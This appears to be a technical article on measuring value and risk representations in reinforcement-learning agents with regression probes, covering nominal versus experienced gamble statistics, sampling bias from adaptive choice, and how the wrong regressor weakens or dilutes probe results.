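# Experienced and nominal outcome statistics when probing reinforcement-learning agents for value and risk

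## What a gamble's statistics are and what a probe measures

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. The reward for an action is often uncertain, so the agent has to try the action repeatedly to learn its value, which is the average reward, and its risk, which is how widely the rewards vary. A researcher can check whether the agent has learned these quantities by looking for them in its activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it turns an input into an action. Researchers usually do this with regression. They assign each option a number for value and a number for risk, then test whether the activations vary with those numbers.

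A gamble's statistics can be calculated from the true payoffs and probabilities, which the researcher programmed, or from the outcomes the agent happened to receive, which are all it had to learn from. After a few dozen tries, the two sets of statistics can still be quite different. A regression on the wrong set can miss a code for value or risk, or falsely detect one. Neuroscientists faced the same choice earlier in studies of animals and people, and much of the method comes from them.

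### Mean, variance and skewness

A gamble is an option that pays one of several amounts, each with a fixed probability. The running example pays 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2011), in *Deconstructing risk*, describe a gamble by three numbers, which follow from its outcomes *m* and their probabilities *p*:

- Mean, or expected value: the sum of *p* × *m*.
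- Variance: the sum of *p* × (*m* − mean)².
- Skewness: the sum of *p* × (*m* − mean)³, divided by variance^(3/2).

The example's mean is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. A win is 9 above the mean and a blank is 1 below it, so the variance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The average of the cubed deviations, weighted by probability, is 0.1 × 729 − 0.9 × 1 = 72. Dividing this by the cube of the standard deviation, 27, gives a skewness of about 2.67.

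Variance measures spread but not its direction, so skewness is useful alongside it. Symmonds and colleagues illustrate this with two houses. In five years house A will be worth £115,000 (probability 0.7), £100,000 (0.15) or £30,000 (0.15); house B will be worth £85,000 (0.7), £100,000 (0.15) or £170,000 (0.15). Both have a mean of £100,000 and the same variance. But A has a skewness of about −1.84 and B has one of about +1.84, because the rare extreme outcome is a large loss for A and a large gain for B.

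Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008), in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, measure value by the mean and risk by the variance or standard deviation. This is the common convention, though *The Affective Impact of Financial Skewness on Neural Activity and Choice* notes behavioral evidence that mean and variance cannot fully explain people's financial choices.

The nominal statistics of a gamble are the mean, variance and skewness calculated from the payoffs and probabilities the experimenter programmed. For the example gamble, they are 1, 9 and 2.67, regardless of who plays it or how often.

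### From programmed odds to activations

An agent can learn a gamble by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the classical rule. For an option that pays at once and ends the trial, it reduces to

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The derivation starts from the expected reward, which the agent cannot compute, and puts the single reward just received in its place. Over many small steps the single rewards average out to the expectation. No programmed probability enters the update at any point.

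In the other route, called in-context learning, a network learns from outcomes in its current input or memory while its weights stay fixed. Jensen trained a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from step to step, on many episodes of a two-armed bandit, a task with two options that each pay out with their own hidden probability. Each episode had new probabilities. Within an episode, the weights stayed fixed and the network received only its previous action, the previous reward and the time. It still settled on the better arm as outcomes came in, so the learning took place in its internal state. A language model also learns in context when it reads a list of past payouts in its prompt and picks the next option accordingly.

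On either route the gamble reaches the activations through a chain:

nominal statistics → experienced statistics → agent's estimate → activations

Experienced statistics are the mean, variance and skewness of the outcomes that a particular agent received. They use the same formulas as the nominal statistics, with the observed frequency of each outcome in place of its probability. The agent's own estimate of a statistic may differ from the experienced value because the agent gives recent outcomes more weight, started from a prior guess, or forgets. The network's activations contain that estimate mixed with whatever else the network is computing.

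An invented record shows how much the first three links can differ. Suppose an agent draws the running example 20 times and wins on the 2nd, 5th and 8th draws. It has won 15% of the time instead of 10%, so its experienced mean is 1.5, its experienced variance 12.75 and its experienced skewness 1.96. Suppose also that the agent uses the update rule with α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0. As Kang shows in lecture notes on bandit problems, with a constant learning rate the estimate is a weighted average of past rewards and the starting value, whose weights shrink by a factor of 1 − α with each further draw. A win of 10 therefore contributes 1 to the estimate at first, 0.9 after one more draw and 0.81 after two. After the 20th draw, the three wins contribute 0.15, 0.21 and 0.28, so the agent's estimate of the mean is 0.64.

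| | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 9 | 2.67 |
| Experienced | 1.5 | 12.75 | 1.96 |
| Agent's estimate | 0.64 | 5.98 | 3.57 |

The agent was lucky, but its estimate is below the true mean because the good outcomes came early. If the same outcomes had arrived in reverse order, every experienced statistic would be the same, but the estimate would be 2.03.

The variance and skewness in the bottom row require the extra assumption that the agent keeps running averages of squared and cubed rewards, updated by the same rule. A plain value learner stores only an estimate of the mean, so it never computes a variance for a probe to find. In distributional reinforcement learning, which Jensen also describes, many units each have one learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes and another for worse ones. Optimistic units, which learn faster from better outcomes, settle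 on higher values than pessimistic units, which learn faster from worse ones. Together, their values describe the whole distribution of rewards, from which variance and skewness can be calculated.

### Encoding models and decoding probes

A researcher can run the regression in either direction. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) borrows its terms from neuroscience. An encoding model predicts activations from candidate variables such as mean and variance, while a decoding model predicts a variable from the activations. People who study artificial networks call decoding models probes and use them much more often than encoding models. The gamble's statistics are the regressors (the variables used to explain or predict another) in an encoding model and the target in a probe, but the researcher faces the same decision about which numbers to use.

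*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) treats successful decoding as evidence that information is present in a format the decoder can exploit. This does not show that the system uses the information. A decoder may also succeed by relying on another feature that correlates with its target. Experienced and nominal means correlate in this way, because the experienced mean is a noisy estimate of the nominal mean.

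Either tool can lead to a false null, which is concluding that a quantity is not represented when it is, or a false positive, which is concluding that it is represented when it is not.

Researchers mostly judge a fit by its R² on held-out data, meaning data not used in the fitting. *The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines this R² by comparing the fitted model with a predictor that ignores the regressors and always guesses the average. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's mean squared error to that of the constant guess. If the constant guess has a mean squared error of 4 on a unit's activations and the model has 3, R² is 0.25. If the model's error is 5, R² is −0.25, meaning the model predicts worse than the constant guess. A linear regression scored on the data it was fitted to cannot have a negative R², and with enough regressors it can score very high even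 if it has learned only noise.

A probe's score can depend heavily on how the researcher splits the data. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, re-examined work that predicts brain responses to text from the activations of language models. Some of that work had scattered neighbouring moments of the same passage across training and test sets. Under such splits, a dummy model that only gave nearby moments similar representations predicted the brain data about as well as the language model GPT2-XL, or better. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the dummy's score fell to zero. The study did not test learning agents, but the same problem applies to them. An agent's states after its 12th and 13th draws share twelve past outcomes, so a random split of draws puts near-copies in both sets. Holding out whole runs avoids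 this.

Holding out runs may still not be enough. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder trained and tested on the same pictures of cats and dogs can succeed by telling the pictures apart, even if there is no code for "cat". Similarly, each gamble has a fixed nominal mean, so if the network has any signal that identifies the gamble on offer, a flexible enough decoder can turn that signal into the nominal mean. Testing the decoder on gambles absent from its training set guards against this.

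### Why the gamble set matters

A gamble that pays 10 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has mean 10*p* and variance 100*p*(1 − *p*), so the mean determines the variance. Schultz and colleagues note that value rises steadily with *p* while risk peaks at *p* = 0.5. If all the gambles in an experiment have *p* below 0.5, mean and variance rise together, and a unit that codes only the mean will look like one that codes risk. Spreading *p* evenly from 0 to 1 reduces the linear correlation between mean and variance to zero. Experiments on dopamine neurons that Schultz and colleagues review did this with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Skewness remains a problem in such a set because it falls steadily as the mean rises.

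Correlated regressors also make the weights hard to interpret in an encoding model that includes them all. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the weight on one regressor depends on which others are in the model, unless it is orthogonal to them. Regressors centred on their averages are orthogonal when they are uncorrelated.

Researchers therefore design sets of gambles to separate these statistics. Symmonds and colleagues assembled 60 lotteries with ten levels of variance and six of skewness, made the two as nearly uncorrelated as they could, and kept the mean between £1.26 and £1.34. Each lottery had between three and nine outcomes. *The chronometry of risk processing in the human cortex* adapted the task with four-outcome lotteries. A two-outcome gamble can have any mean, variance and skewness if both payoffs and the probability are free to vary, so Symmonds and colleagues go too far when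 they say that several outcomes are essential for controlling the moments independently. Using several outcomes is still good advice, because the skewness of a two-outcome gamble depends only on the probability, and no regression could distinguish a code for skewness from a code for the chance of the better outcome.

These precautions apply to the nominal statistics. The experienced statistics of an agent that samples the gambles may still be correlated. In the record of 20 draws, for example, the extra win raised both the experienced mean and variance and lowered the experienced skewness.

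### Which link should supply the regressor?

Nominal statistics are convenient because they are the same for every agent and are known before the first run. Experienced statistics require a log of every outcome each agent received. The agent's estimate is closest to the activations and would be the natural regressor if it could be read directly, but computing it requires a model of how the agent learns. For the simple update rule, that model is one line long. A trained recurrent network has no explicitly written update rule. If the researcher assumes the wrong learning rate, the computed estimate will also differ from the agent's own.

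Nominal statistics are a natural choice, as Jensen's analysis of a bandit network shows. To display what the network had learned, Jensen grouped its internal states by the programmed reward probability and averaged over 100 episodes for each probability. The averages fell in different regions for different probabilities. This is a sound way to show that the network adapts, because averaging mostly cancels the luck of single episodes. In any one episode, though, the network had only that episode's outcomes as evidence, so a probe of single episodes has to account for them.

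Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of nominal and experienced regressors in a risk probe of a reinforcement-learning agent, but brain research offers a format for one. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) treat each set of regressors as a hypothesis about what the activity represents and compare how well the sets predict held-out data. They also estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach, from how consistent the responses are when the same stimulus repeats. For a learning agent, however, the same gamble presented after different histories is not the same stimulus. A ceiling that treats these presentations as repeats counts the effect of experience as noise, so it limits a nominal regressor, but an experienced one could in principle beat it.

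When the agent instead receives the odds in words or symbols, the nominal statistics are the right place to start, because its estimate doesn't depend on sampled outcomes. Participants in the study by Symmonds and colleagues saw each lottery as a pie chart showing its payoffs and probabilities, and a language model whose prompt offers "10 with probability 0.1" is in the same position. Psychologists have long distinguished between learning the odds from a description and learning them from experience because people choose differently in the two situations, a difference known as the description–experience gap. Schultz and colleagues make a related distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are only partly known. By that definition, an agent that has drawn a gamble 20 times still faces ambiguity. Some experiments combine description and experience.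 Symmonds and colleagues played out one lottery for real after every ten choices, so their participants had the full odds for all 180 trials and saw outcomes for 18.

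## How an agent's sample departs from the true statistics, in theory

The gap between an agent's experienced statistics and the nominal ones depends on how many outcomes the agent draws and what makes it draw them. In the simplest case, the agent draws from each gamble a fixed number of times, n, regardless of the outcomes. The gap is then due only to chance, and standard probability theory gives its likely size.

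### Rare outcomes in a fixed number of draws

An outcome with probability p fails to appear in n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n. The running example pays out with probability 0.1, so an agent that draws it 20 times never wins with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. An agent that never wins has no evidence that the gamble is risky. Its experienced mean and variance are both 0, and its experienced skewness is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. If the probability of a win were 0.025, the chance of missing it in 20 draws would be about 0.60. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a win, an agent needs 29 draws when the probability of a win is 0.1 and 119 when it is 0.025.

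The number of wins follows a binomial distribution with an average of np, so across many agents the observed frequency of wins averages exactly p. When wins are rare, the distribution is skewed, because the count cannot fall below zero but can rise well above np. The skewness is (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.60 for the running example. A few agents with many wins pull up the average, and more agents fall below it than above it.

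| Wins in 20 draws | Share of agents | Experienced mean | Experienced variance | Experienced skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 27% | 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 29% | 1 | 9 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.5 | 12.75 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 9% | 2 | 16 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3% | 2.5 | 18.75 | 1.15 |

The remaining 1% win six times or more. Overall, 39% of agents win less often than the odds imply and 32% win more often. With five draws the imbalance is much larger, since 59% of agents never win.

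The common rule that most samplers see a rare event less often than its probability implies works well for very small samples but can fail for larger ones. If a win has a 10% probability, 58% of agents have won at least twice after 19 draws, and two wins in 19 is slightly more than 10%. The direction of the typical error can change with a single draw, so it is safer to calculate the binomial probabilities for the actual sample size.

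### Sampling error of the mean, variance and skewness

If a gamble has variance v, the experienced mean after n draws varies around the nominal mean with variance v/n. For the running example this is 9/20 = 0.45, which gives a standard deviation of 0.67. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many draws.

The experienced variance is slightly too low on average, at (n − 1)/n times the true variance, because it measures spread around the agent's own average, which fits the agent's outcomes better than the true mean does. After 20 draws of the example, it averages 8.55 instead of 9. Its random error is a bigger problem, because squaring the deviations makes the variance depend mostly on the rare extreme outcomes, and a small sample contains very few of them.

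Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the variance squared, measures how much the extremes matter. For a gamble with kurtosis K, the standard deviation of the experienced variance is roughly √((K − 1)/n) times the nominal variance. *Skewness-Kurtosis* (2025) gives the Pearson bound, under which kurtosis is always at least skewness² + 1. The relative error of the experienced variance is therefore at least about |skewness|/√n, so a strongly skewed gamble always has an unreliable experienced variance in a small sample. A two-outcome gamble meets this bound exactly. For the running example, the relative error is 2.67/√20, or about 60%, and an agent would need about 700 draws to reduce it to 10%.

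The mean of this gamble looks just as unreliable, with an error of 0.67 on a mean of 1, but this is because one payoff is zero. If the gamble paid 20 or 10 instead of 10 or 0, the error would still be 0.67, but the mean would be 11, so the relative error would be only 6%. The relative error of the variance would still be about 60%.

Skewness is even less stable, because it cubes the deviations and its sampling error depends on their sixth powers. In the table, getting one win fewer than expected raises the experienced skewness from 2.67 to 4.13.

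Sample skewness also has a limit. *Skewness-Kurtosis* credits Wilkins and Kirby with proving that the skewness of n outcomes cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1) in absolute value. A sample reaches this limit when all its outcomes but one are equal, as when an agent has won exactly once. At n = 20 the limit is 18/√19 = 4.13. A gamble with a 2.5% chance of a win has a nominal skewness of 6.1, so no agent can observe that skewness in 20 draws. Six in ten agents will see no win, which leaves their sample skewness undefined, and the others will observe a skewness of 4.13 or less. The limit reaches 6.1 only at 40 draws, when a single win is exactly 2.5% of the outcomes.

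The errors in the three statistics are also related. An agent that wins too often in a right-skewed gamble gets too high a mean and, usually, too high a variance. The covariance of these two errors is close to the average cubed deviation divided by n. Their correlation is 0.99 for 20 draws of the running example and zero for a symmetric gamble.

### Constant learning rates and replay buffers

More draws do not always make an agent's estimate more accurate. Under the update rule with a constant learning rate α, an outcome from k draws ago has weight α(1 − α)^k in the current estimate. Once the starting value has faded, the variance of the estimate is v times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to vα/(2 − α). A plain average of n draws has variance v/n. The two are equal when

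n = (2 − α)/α.

This is the agent's effective sample size. It is 19 at α = 0.1 and 199 at α = 0.01, however long training lasts. With α = 0.1, the agent's estimate in the running example still has a standard deviation of 0.69 after a million draws, slightly worse than a plain average of 20 draws. If the learning rate instead falls as 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all draws so far and keeps improving.

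The effective sample size of 19 measures the noise in the estimate, not the number of outcomes that influence it. The last 19 draws carry 86% of the weight, and earlier draws carry the rest. At any late point in training, there is a 12% chance that the last 20 draws in the running example were all blanks, which would have shrunk the estimate to 12% of its previous value. So even after a long training run, the nominal mean may still differ substantially from what the agent has learned. The formula is only a rough guide for deep networks, where the optimiser and the parameters shared between gambles also affect how quickly the influence of old outcomes fades.

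Many deep reinforcement-learning agents also store past outcomes in a replay buffer and repeatedly train on random batches drawn from it. Replaying an outcome adds no new evidence. An agent that replays 20 outcomes 50 times each makes 1,000 updates, but the chance that its data contain no win is still 0.12. Once the buffer is full, new outcomes replace the oldest. If the agent replays often enough, its estimate approaches the average of the outcomes currently in the buffer, which may be quite different from the average of all the outcomes it has received.

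Some agents use prioritised replay, which picks surprising outcomes more often. Suppose a buffer holds 2 wins worth 10 each and 18 blanks worth 0, and the agent replays each win three times as often as each blank. Wins then make up 25% of training outcomes instead of 10%, and the estimate moves towards 2.5 instead of 1 unless the algorithm shrinks the updates from wins to correct for this.

A buffer usually holds the outcomes of all the gambles together. A gamble the agent seldom chooses takes up little of the buffer, and if the agent stops choosing it, its outcomes eventually disappear.

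### When outcomes decide what the agent draws next

Agents that learn from rewards rarely sample every option a fixed number of times, because they return to options that have given high rewards. This adaptive sampling adds a systematic error to the random sampling error.

Suppose an option pays +σ or −σ with equal probability, so its true mean is 0. An agent draws it once, and draws it a second time only if the first draw was a gain. Half of all agents lose and stop with an average of −σ. A quarter gain twice and have an average of +σ. The last quarter gain and then lose, for an average of 0. The expected estimate is

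½ × (−σ) + ¼ × σ + ¼ × 0 = −σ/4.

Every draw was fair and every agent averaged correctly. The bias arises because agents stop after a bad first draw but average a good one with a second draw. Experienced variance is also too low. It averages σ²/4, compared with a nominal variance of σ², because only the agents that gain and then lose see any variation. If every agent drew twice, it would average σ²/2.

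*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that the bias in an option's sample mean is exactly minus the covariance between that mean and the option's number of draws, divided by the expected number of draws. In the two-draw case, the covariance is 0.375σ and the expected number of draws is 1.5, which gives −σ/4 again. The paper also proves that the expected total payoff equals the true mean times the expected number of draws. Dividing the total payoff of many such agents by their total number of draws will therefore give a value close to the true mean of 0, but averaging the agents' own averages will give a value close to −σ/4.

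*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves the downward bias for any agent that meets two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an option with a given average, it would also choose it with a higher average, all else equal. Second, if the agent passes over an option, that option's past outcomes don't influence which of the others it picks. The expected average of an option then never exceeds its true mean, and equals it only if the option's outcomes don't affect how often the agent draws it. ε-greedy is one algorithm that meets both conditions. It picks the option with the highest average so far, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random.

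Nie and colleagues work out a case with two options that pay 1 or 0, with win probabilities μ₁ and μ₂. The agent draws once from each option, then draws again from the one that paid more, choosing the first in a tie. After these three draws, the bias of the sample mean is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for the first option and −½μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for the second. If the first option is the running example, which pays 10 with probability 0.1, and the second pays 10 with probability 0.5, the biases are −0.225 on a mean of 1 and −1.125 on a mean of 5. The option with the higher mean has the larger absolute bias, but both estimates are 22.5% too low on average.

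Shin and colleagues call this work misleading for practitioners because it covers only the case where the option and the time of examination are both fixed in advance. Stopping the experiment after good results, or picking an option to study because it did well, biases the mean upwards. If an agent's record of the running example ends at its first win, the expected frequency of wins in that record is 0.256, so the experienced mean averages 2.56 instead of 1. A researcher could cause this bias without noticing by probing each agent as soon as it has found the win, or by analysing only the gamble it prefers. The net bias can then be upward or downward.

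### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation theorists call the downward bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed it as an alternative to explanations of risk aversion and resistance to change based on people's character. The bias arises because a learner that underestimates an option avoids it and never discovers the mistake, while one that overestimates it keeps choosing it and finds out.

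Early versions of the theory assumed that a bad experience could end sampling. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that reducing sampling after a bad experience also biases the learner's estimate downward. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141σ because the later draws dilute a positive start more than a negative one. The expected final average is about 0.17 if the first two draws average +1, since they are 2 of 12 draws, but about −0.67 if they average −1, since they are then 2 of 3.

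Most learners in this example end up below the true mean. Denrell reports 58.7% for σ = 1 and 58.3% for σ = 5. The share cannot depend on σ, because multiplying every payoff by five doesn't change which averages are negative. An exact calculation gives 58.5% for both. But the size of the bias grows in proportion to σ, so the riskier of two options with the same mean will look worse.

For any payoff distribution with a finite mean, the bias equals the covariance between the learner's first average and the weight that average keeps in the final one. If the learner draws more after a high first average, that average keeps less weight and the bias is negative, whereas drawing more after a low first average makes the bias positive. The same argument applies with a constant learning rate α, where the first estimate keeps weight (1 − α)^m after m further draws, so weighting recent payoffs more heavily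 doesn't remove the bias.

A Bayesian learner combines its draws with a prior belief about what options are usually worth, and so allows for the size of its sample. Denrell proves that its beliefs are unbiased on average. If the options' true means follow the prior, the average final belief across many learners equals the prior mean, however they sampled. But if higher beliefs lead to more draws, and payoffs and prior are both normal, most learners end up below that mean. With the same two-then-ten-or-one rule and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, 53.4% of learners finish below 0 when the payoffs have variance 1, and 57.7% when they have variance 5. The low beliefs rest on few draws, so they stay close to the prior mean. The high beliefs are fewer but more extreme, which keeps the average belief equal to the prior mean.

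A Bayesian estimate of any single option's mean can be far from the true value even without adaptive sampling. If the true mean is 5, the prior is centred on 0, and the prior and the payoff noise both have variance 1, the expected estimate after one draw is 2.5. The draw averages 5, so the agent's estimate is on average further from the nominal mean than the experienced mean is.

The bias shrinks as the agent draws more, at a rate that depends on the algorithm and on the other options. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives its size for upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms. These algorithms add a bonus to each option's average and choose the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent draws that option more. In long runs, an option that is clearly the best has almost no bias. A clearly worse option has a bias of about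 one over its number of draws, which is small compared with the random error from so few draws.

The bias behaves differently when options tie for best. Under the standard algorithm, UCB1, each tied option has a bias of about 2(1 − 1/m)σ/√(2 log T) standard errors after T draws, where m is the number of tied options and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. For two options that each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability, this is about 0.13 standard errors after 1,000 draws and 0.10 after a million. The bias is small, but it shrinks slowly with more data and is larger for options with more variance. Ties are common in research on risk because experimenters equalise the means of gambles to isolate the effect of variance. More exploration reduces the bias, but the agent then collects less reward.

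### Why ε-greedy learners come to avoid risk

If an agent underestimates risky options and then acts on its estimates, it will look risk averse even though nobody designed it to be. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) proves this for ε-greedy. In its example, one lever always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The algorithm tracks only average rewards, yet the probability that it chooses the safe lever approaches 1.

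The theorem has three conditions. The exploration rate ε must fall to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite, as with 1/t. The options with the highest average payoff must include one that pays a fixed amount. The other options must have symmetric, continuous payoff distributions, though the proof also covers the two-valued lever above.

The proof tracks the running total of the risky lever's payoffs. When the total is positive, the lever has the higher average, so the agent pulls it almost every time and the total changes quickly. To be positive late in the run, the total must usually have stayed above zero through many pulls, and the chance that a fair random walk does so for t steps is only about 1/√(πt). When the total is negative, the agent pulls the lever only when exploring, so the total rarely changes and can stay negative for a long time.

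A rough calculation for a fixed ε of 0.1 shows the size of this effect. The agent pulls the risky lever with probability 0.95 when it is ahead and 0.05 when it is behind, so in the same amount of time the total moves about √(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.4 times as far above zero as below it. Since the gamble is fair, the expected total stays at zero, so the smaller negative totals must be about 4.4 times as common as the positive ones. The risky lever is therefore ahead about 19% of the time, and this share falls towards zero as ε does, in line with the theorem.

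Haupt and Narayanan tested the conditions in simulations. The learner also avoided risk when payoffs were asymmetric, and it partly avoided risk when no option was completely safe. When the risky option paid 0.1 more on average than the safe one, the learner avoided it for a long time before switching to it.

One of their corrections divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that option. Rewards from options the agent is less likely to choose then count for more, and the running total moves equally fast on both sides of zero. They prove that this makes the learner risk neutral between two options with mean 0, one of them safe, if exploration falls more slowly than 1/√t. The theorem omits the minus sign in the exponent of the exploration rate, but a later proposition includes it. In simulations, the correction failed when there was less exploration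 or a third option.

The other correction adds a UCB-style bonus to each average. It works for any number of options with equal means if the bonus is large enough.

Dividing each reward by the choice probability itself, instead of its square root, removes the bias from the estimates, but in Haupt and Narayanan's simulations it made the learner risk seeking. This is because, in the calculation above, the total now moves 4.4 times as far below zero as above it, so the risky lever is ahead 81% of the time. With UCB, by contrast, the learner chooses tied options about equally often in the long run, but its averages are still slightly too low, especially for the riskier options. Risk-neutral choices are therefore weak evidence that an agent's estimates are unbiased, and risk-averse choices do not show that it has any estimate of risk.

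Skewness can reverse the effect. An option that usually yields a little more than the safe one but occasionally loses a lot will look good in most small samples, so a learner may come to prefer it. The effect weakens if the agent also sees the rewards it would have received from the options it did not choose, because it can then correct a bad impression of an option without choosing it again.

### Evidence from people

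Denrell considers the experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals to be good. In a large recent test, reported in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier had 185 people choose between safer and riskier options alone and 400 do so in groups of two to eight. Many participants were too cautious when the risky option paid more on average.

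Their model learner uses the update rule with learning rate α. It chooses the option with the higher estimate more often, and a parameter β sets how strong this preference is. In the basic version of the task, the theory predicts that the learner will end up preferring the safe option, despite its lower average payoff, when α(1 + β) exceeds 2. Equivalently, in the units of that task, the learner becomes risk averse when β exceeds its effective sample size, (2 − α)/α. This threshold is 19 when α = 0.1 and 3 when α = 0.5.

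Working in a group reduced the aversion. In the model, members see one another's choices but not one another's earnings, and a moderate tendency to copy makes them try the risky option again often enough to correct a bad first impression. This fits the sampling explanation better than a fixed dislike of risk, because more information about the option would not remove a fixed dislike.

The main evidence against the effect comes from *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009), which reports two experiments with changing odds. The typical participant did not become risk averse. As the theory assumes, people repeated a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss. But they were still more likely to choose the risky option after losing on it than after choosing the safe option, so they kept collecting outcomes that could correct a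 bad impression. Returning after a loss also makes more sense when the odds keep changing than when they are fixed. These experiments show that the theory's key assumption, a large enough drop in sampling after bad outcomes, does not hold for every learner or task, though they do not challenge its mathematics.

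## How the wrong regressor misleads a probe, in theory

Suppose one unit in a trained agent codes only the experienced mean of the gamble on offer, not its risk. The unit's activation rises by 1 when the experienced mean rises by 1. A researcher who doesn't know this regresses its activation on the gamble's nominal statistics.

Each gamble in the main example pays a base amount with probability 0.9 and that amount plus 10 with probability 0.1. The gambles all have a variance of 9, as in the running example, and differ only in the base amount. The researcher has chosen the base amounts so that the nominal means have a variance of 1 across the set. The agent draws each gamble n times, regardless of the outcomes.

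### Nominal regressors in an encoding model

An agent's experienced mean is the nominal mean plus luck, which averages zero, has variance v/n, and is unrelated to the nominal mean. When the researcher uses the nominal mean as the regressor in an encoding model, the true cause of the activation, the experienced mean, is therefore scattered around the regressor. Statisticians call this Berkson error, as opposed to classical error, in which the regressor is scattered around the true cause.

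Both kinds of error have occurred in research on radon exposure. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a case in which researchers measured some people's exposure individually, with random error, and assigned the area average to people with missing data. The individual readings have classical error because they scatter around each person's true exposure. The area averages have Berkson error because the true exposures scatter around the assigned value. The nominal mean is like the area average because every agent gets the same value, whatever outcomes it experienced.

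Berkson error does not bias the slope of a straight-line relationship. The luck simply joins the unexplained part of the activation, so over many agents the slope on the nominal mean averages 1, which is correct. The fit is worse, though. Even if the unit has no other noise, R² cannot on average exceed

Var(m) / (Var(m) + v/n),

where Var(m) is the variance of the nominal means across the gambles. With Var(m) = 1, v = 9 and n = 20, the limit is 1/1.45, or 0.69. With five draws it is 1/2.8, or 0.36, so 64% of the variation in a perfect value unit would look like noise. A researcher could easily conclude that the unit mostly codes something else.

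More training removes this limit only if the agent's estimate keeps improving. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 has an effective sample size of 19, so the limit for its estimate stays at 0.68 however long it trains.

Sherlock, Boon and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of error in *Does Timing Matter?*, using 1,000 datasets of 50 points for each design. Berkson error widened the confidence intervals but left the estimated slopes centred on the true value. Classical error made the slopes consistently too low and hardly widened the intervals, so an analyst would be confident in a wrong estimate.

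### Nominal targets in a decoding probe

A decoding probe reverses the regression, which also changes the type of error. The activation is now the predictor, and it equals the nominal mean plus luck, so it measures its target with classical error. This error causes regression dilution: it multiplies the slope by the reliability ratio, the variance of the true quantity divided by the variance of its noisy measurement. The ratio here is again Var(m)/(Var(m) + v/n), so the slope is 0.69 after 20 draws and 0.36 after five.

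After 20 draws, a probe trained on nominal means will decode a gamble whose nominal mean is 2 above the set's average as only 1.38 above it, averaged over many agents. This shrinkage comes from the probe, not from the agent's values, since the unit follows the experienced mean one for one. Extreme activations are partly due to luck in the draws, so the fitted probe pulls its estimates toward the average. With the experienced mean as the target, the slope and R² would both be 1.

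Always using experienced statistics doesn't avoid errors either, because the opposite mistake is possible when an agent knows the odds from a description. Its unit then codes the nominal mean, so an encoding model with the experienced mean as regressor has the classical error. The slope is 0.69 in that model and 1 in a probe trained to predict the experienced mean.

### Why codes of variance and skewness are easier to miss

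The same algebra applies to a unit that codes only the experienced variance, but the sampling error is much larger. *The Sample Variance*, a set of teaching notes, gives its exact size. In terms of the kurtosis K, the variance of the sample variance is

(v²/n) × (K − (n − 3)/(n − 1)).

For gambles with a 0.1 chance of the better payoff, K is 8.11. Suppose the researcher varies the gap between the two payoffs so that half the gambles have a variance of 6 and half have 12, which gives the unit differences in risk to code. The average variance is still 9, and the nominal means still have a variance of 1. The table shows the highest R² that a noiseless unit can reach on average when the researcher regresses it on the matching nominal statistic.

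| Draws per gamble | Unit codes experienced mean | Unit codes experienced variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The variance unit needs about 160 draws per gamble to match the mean unit's limit at 20 draws. In a decoding probe, these limits are also the slopes, so after 20 draws the decoded variances of the two groups of gambles would differ by 1.3 on average instead of 6.

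Such a unit could easily fail a significance test. An R² of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47, and with 12 gambles a correlation must exceed 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, a test on one agent would detect a perfect variance unit about a third of the time and a perfect mean unit about 95% of the time. If a researcher finds value but not risk in an agent, the reason may only be that variance is harder to estimate than the mean.

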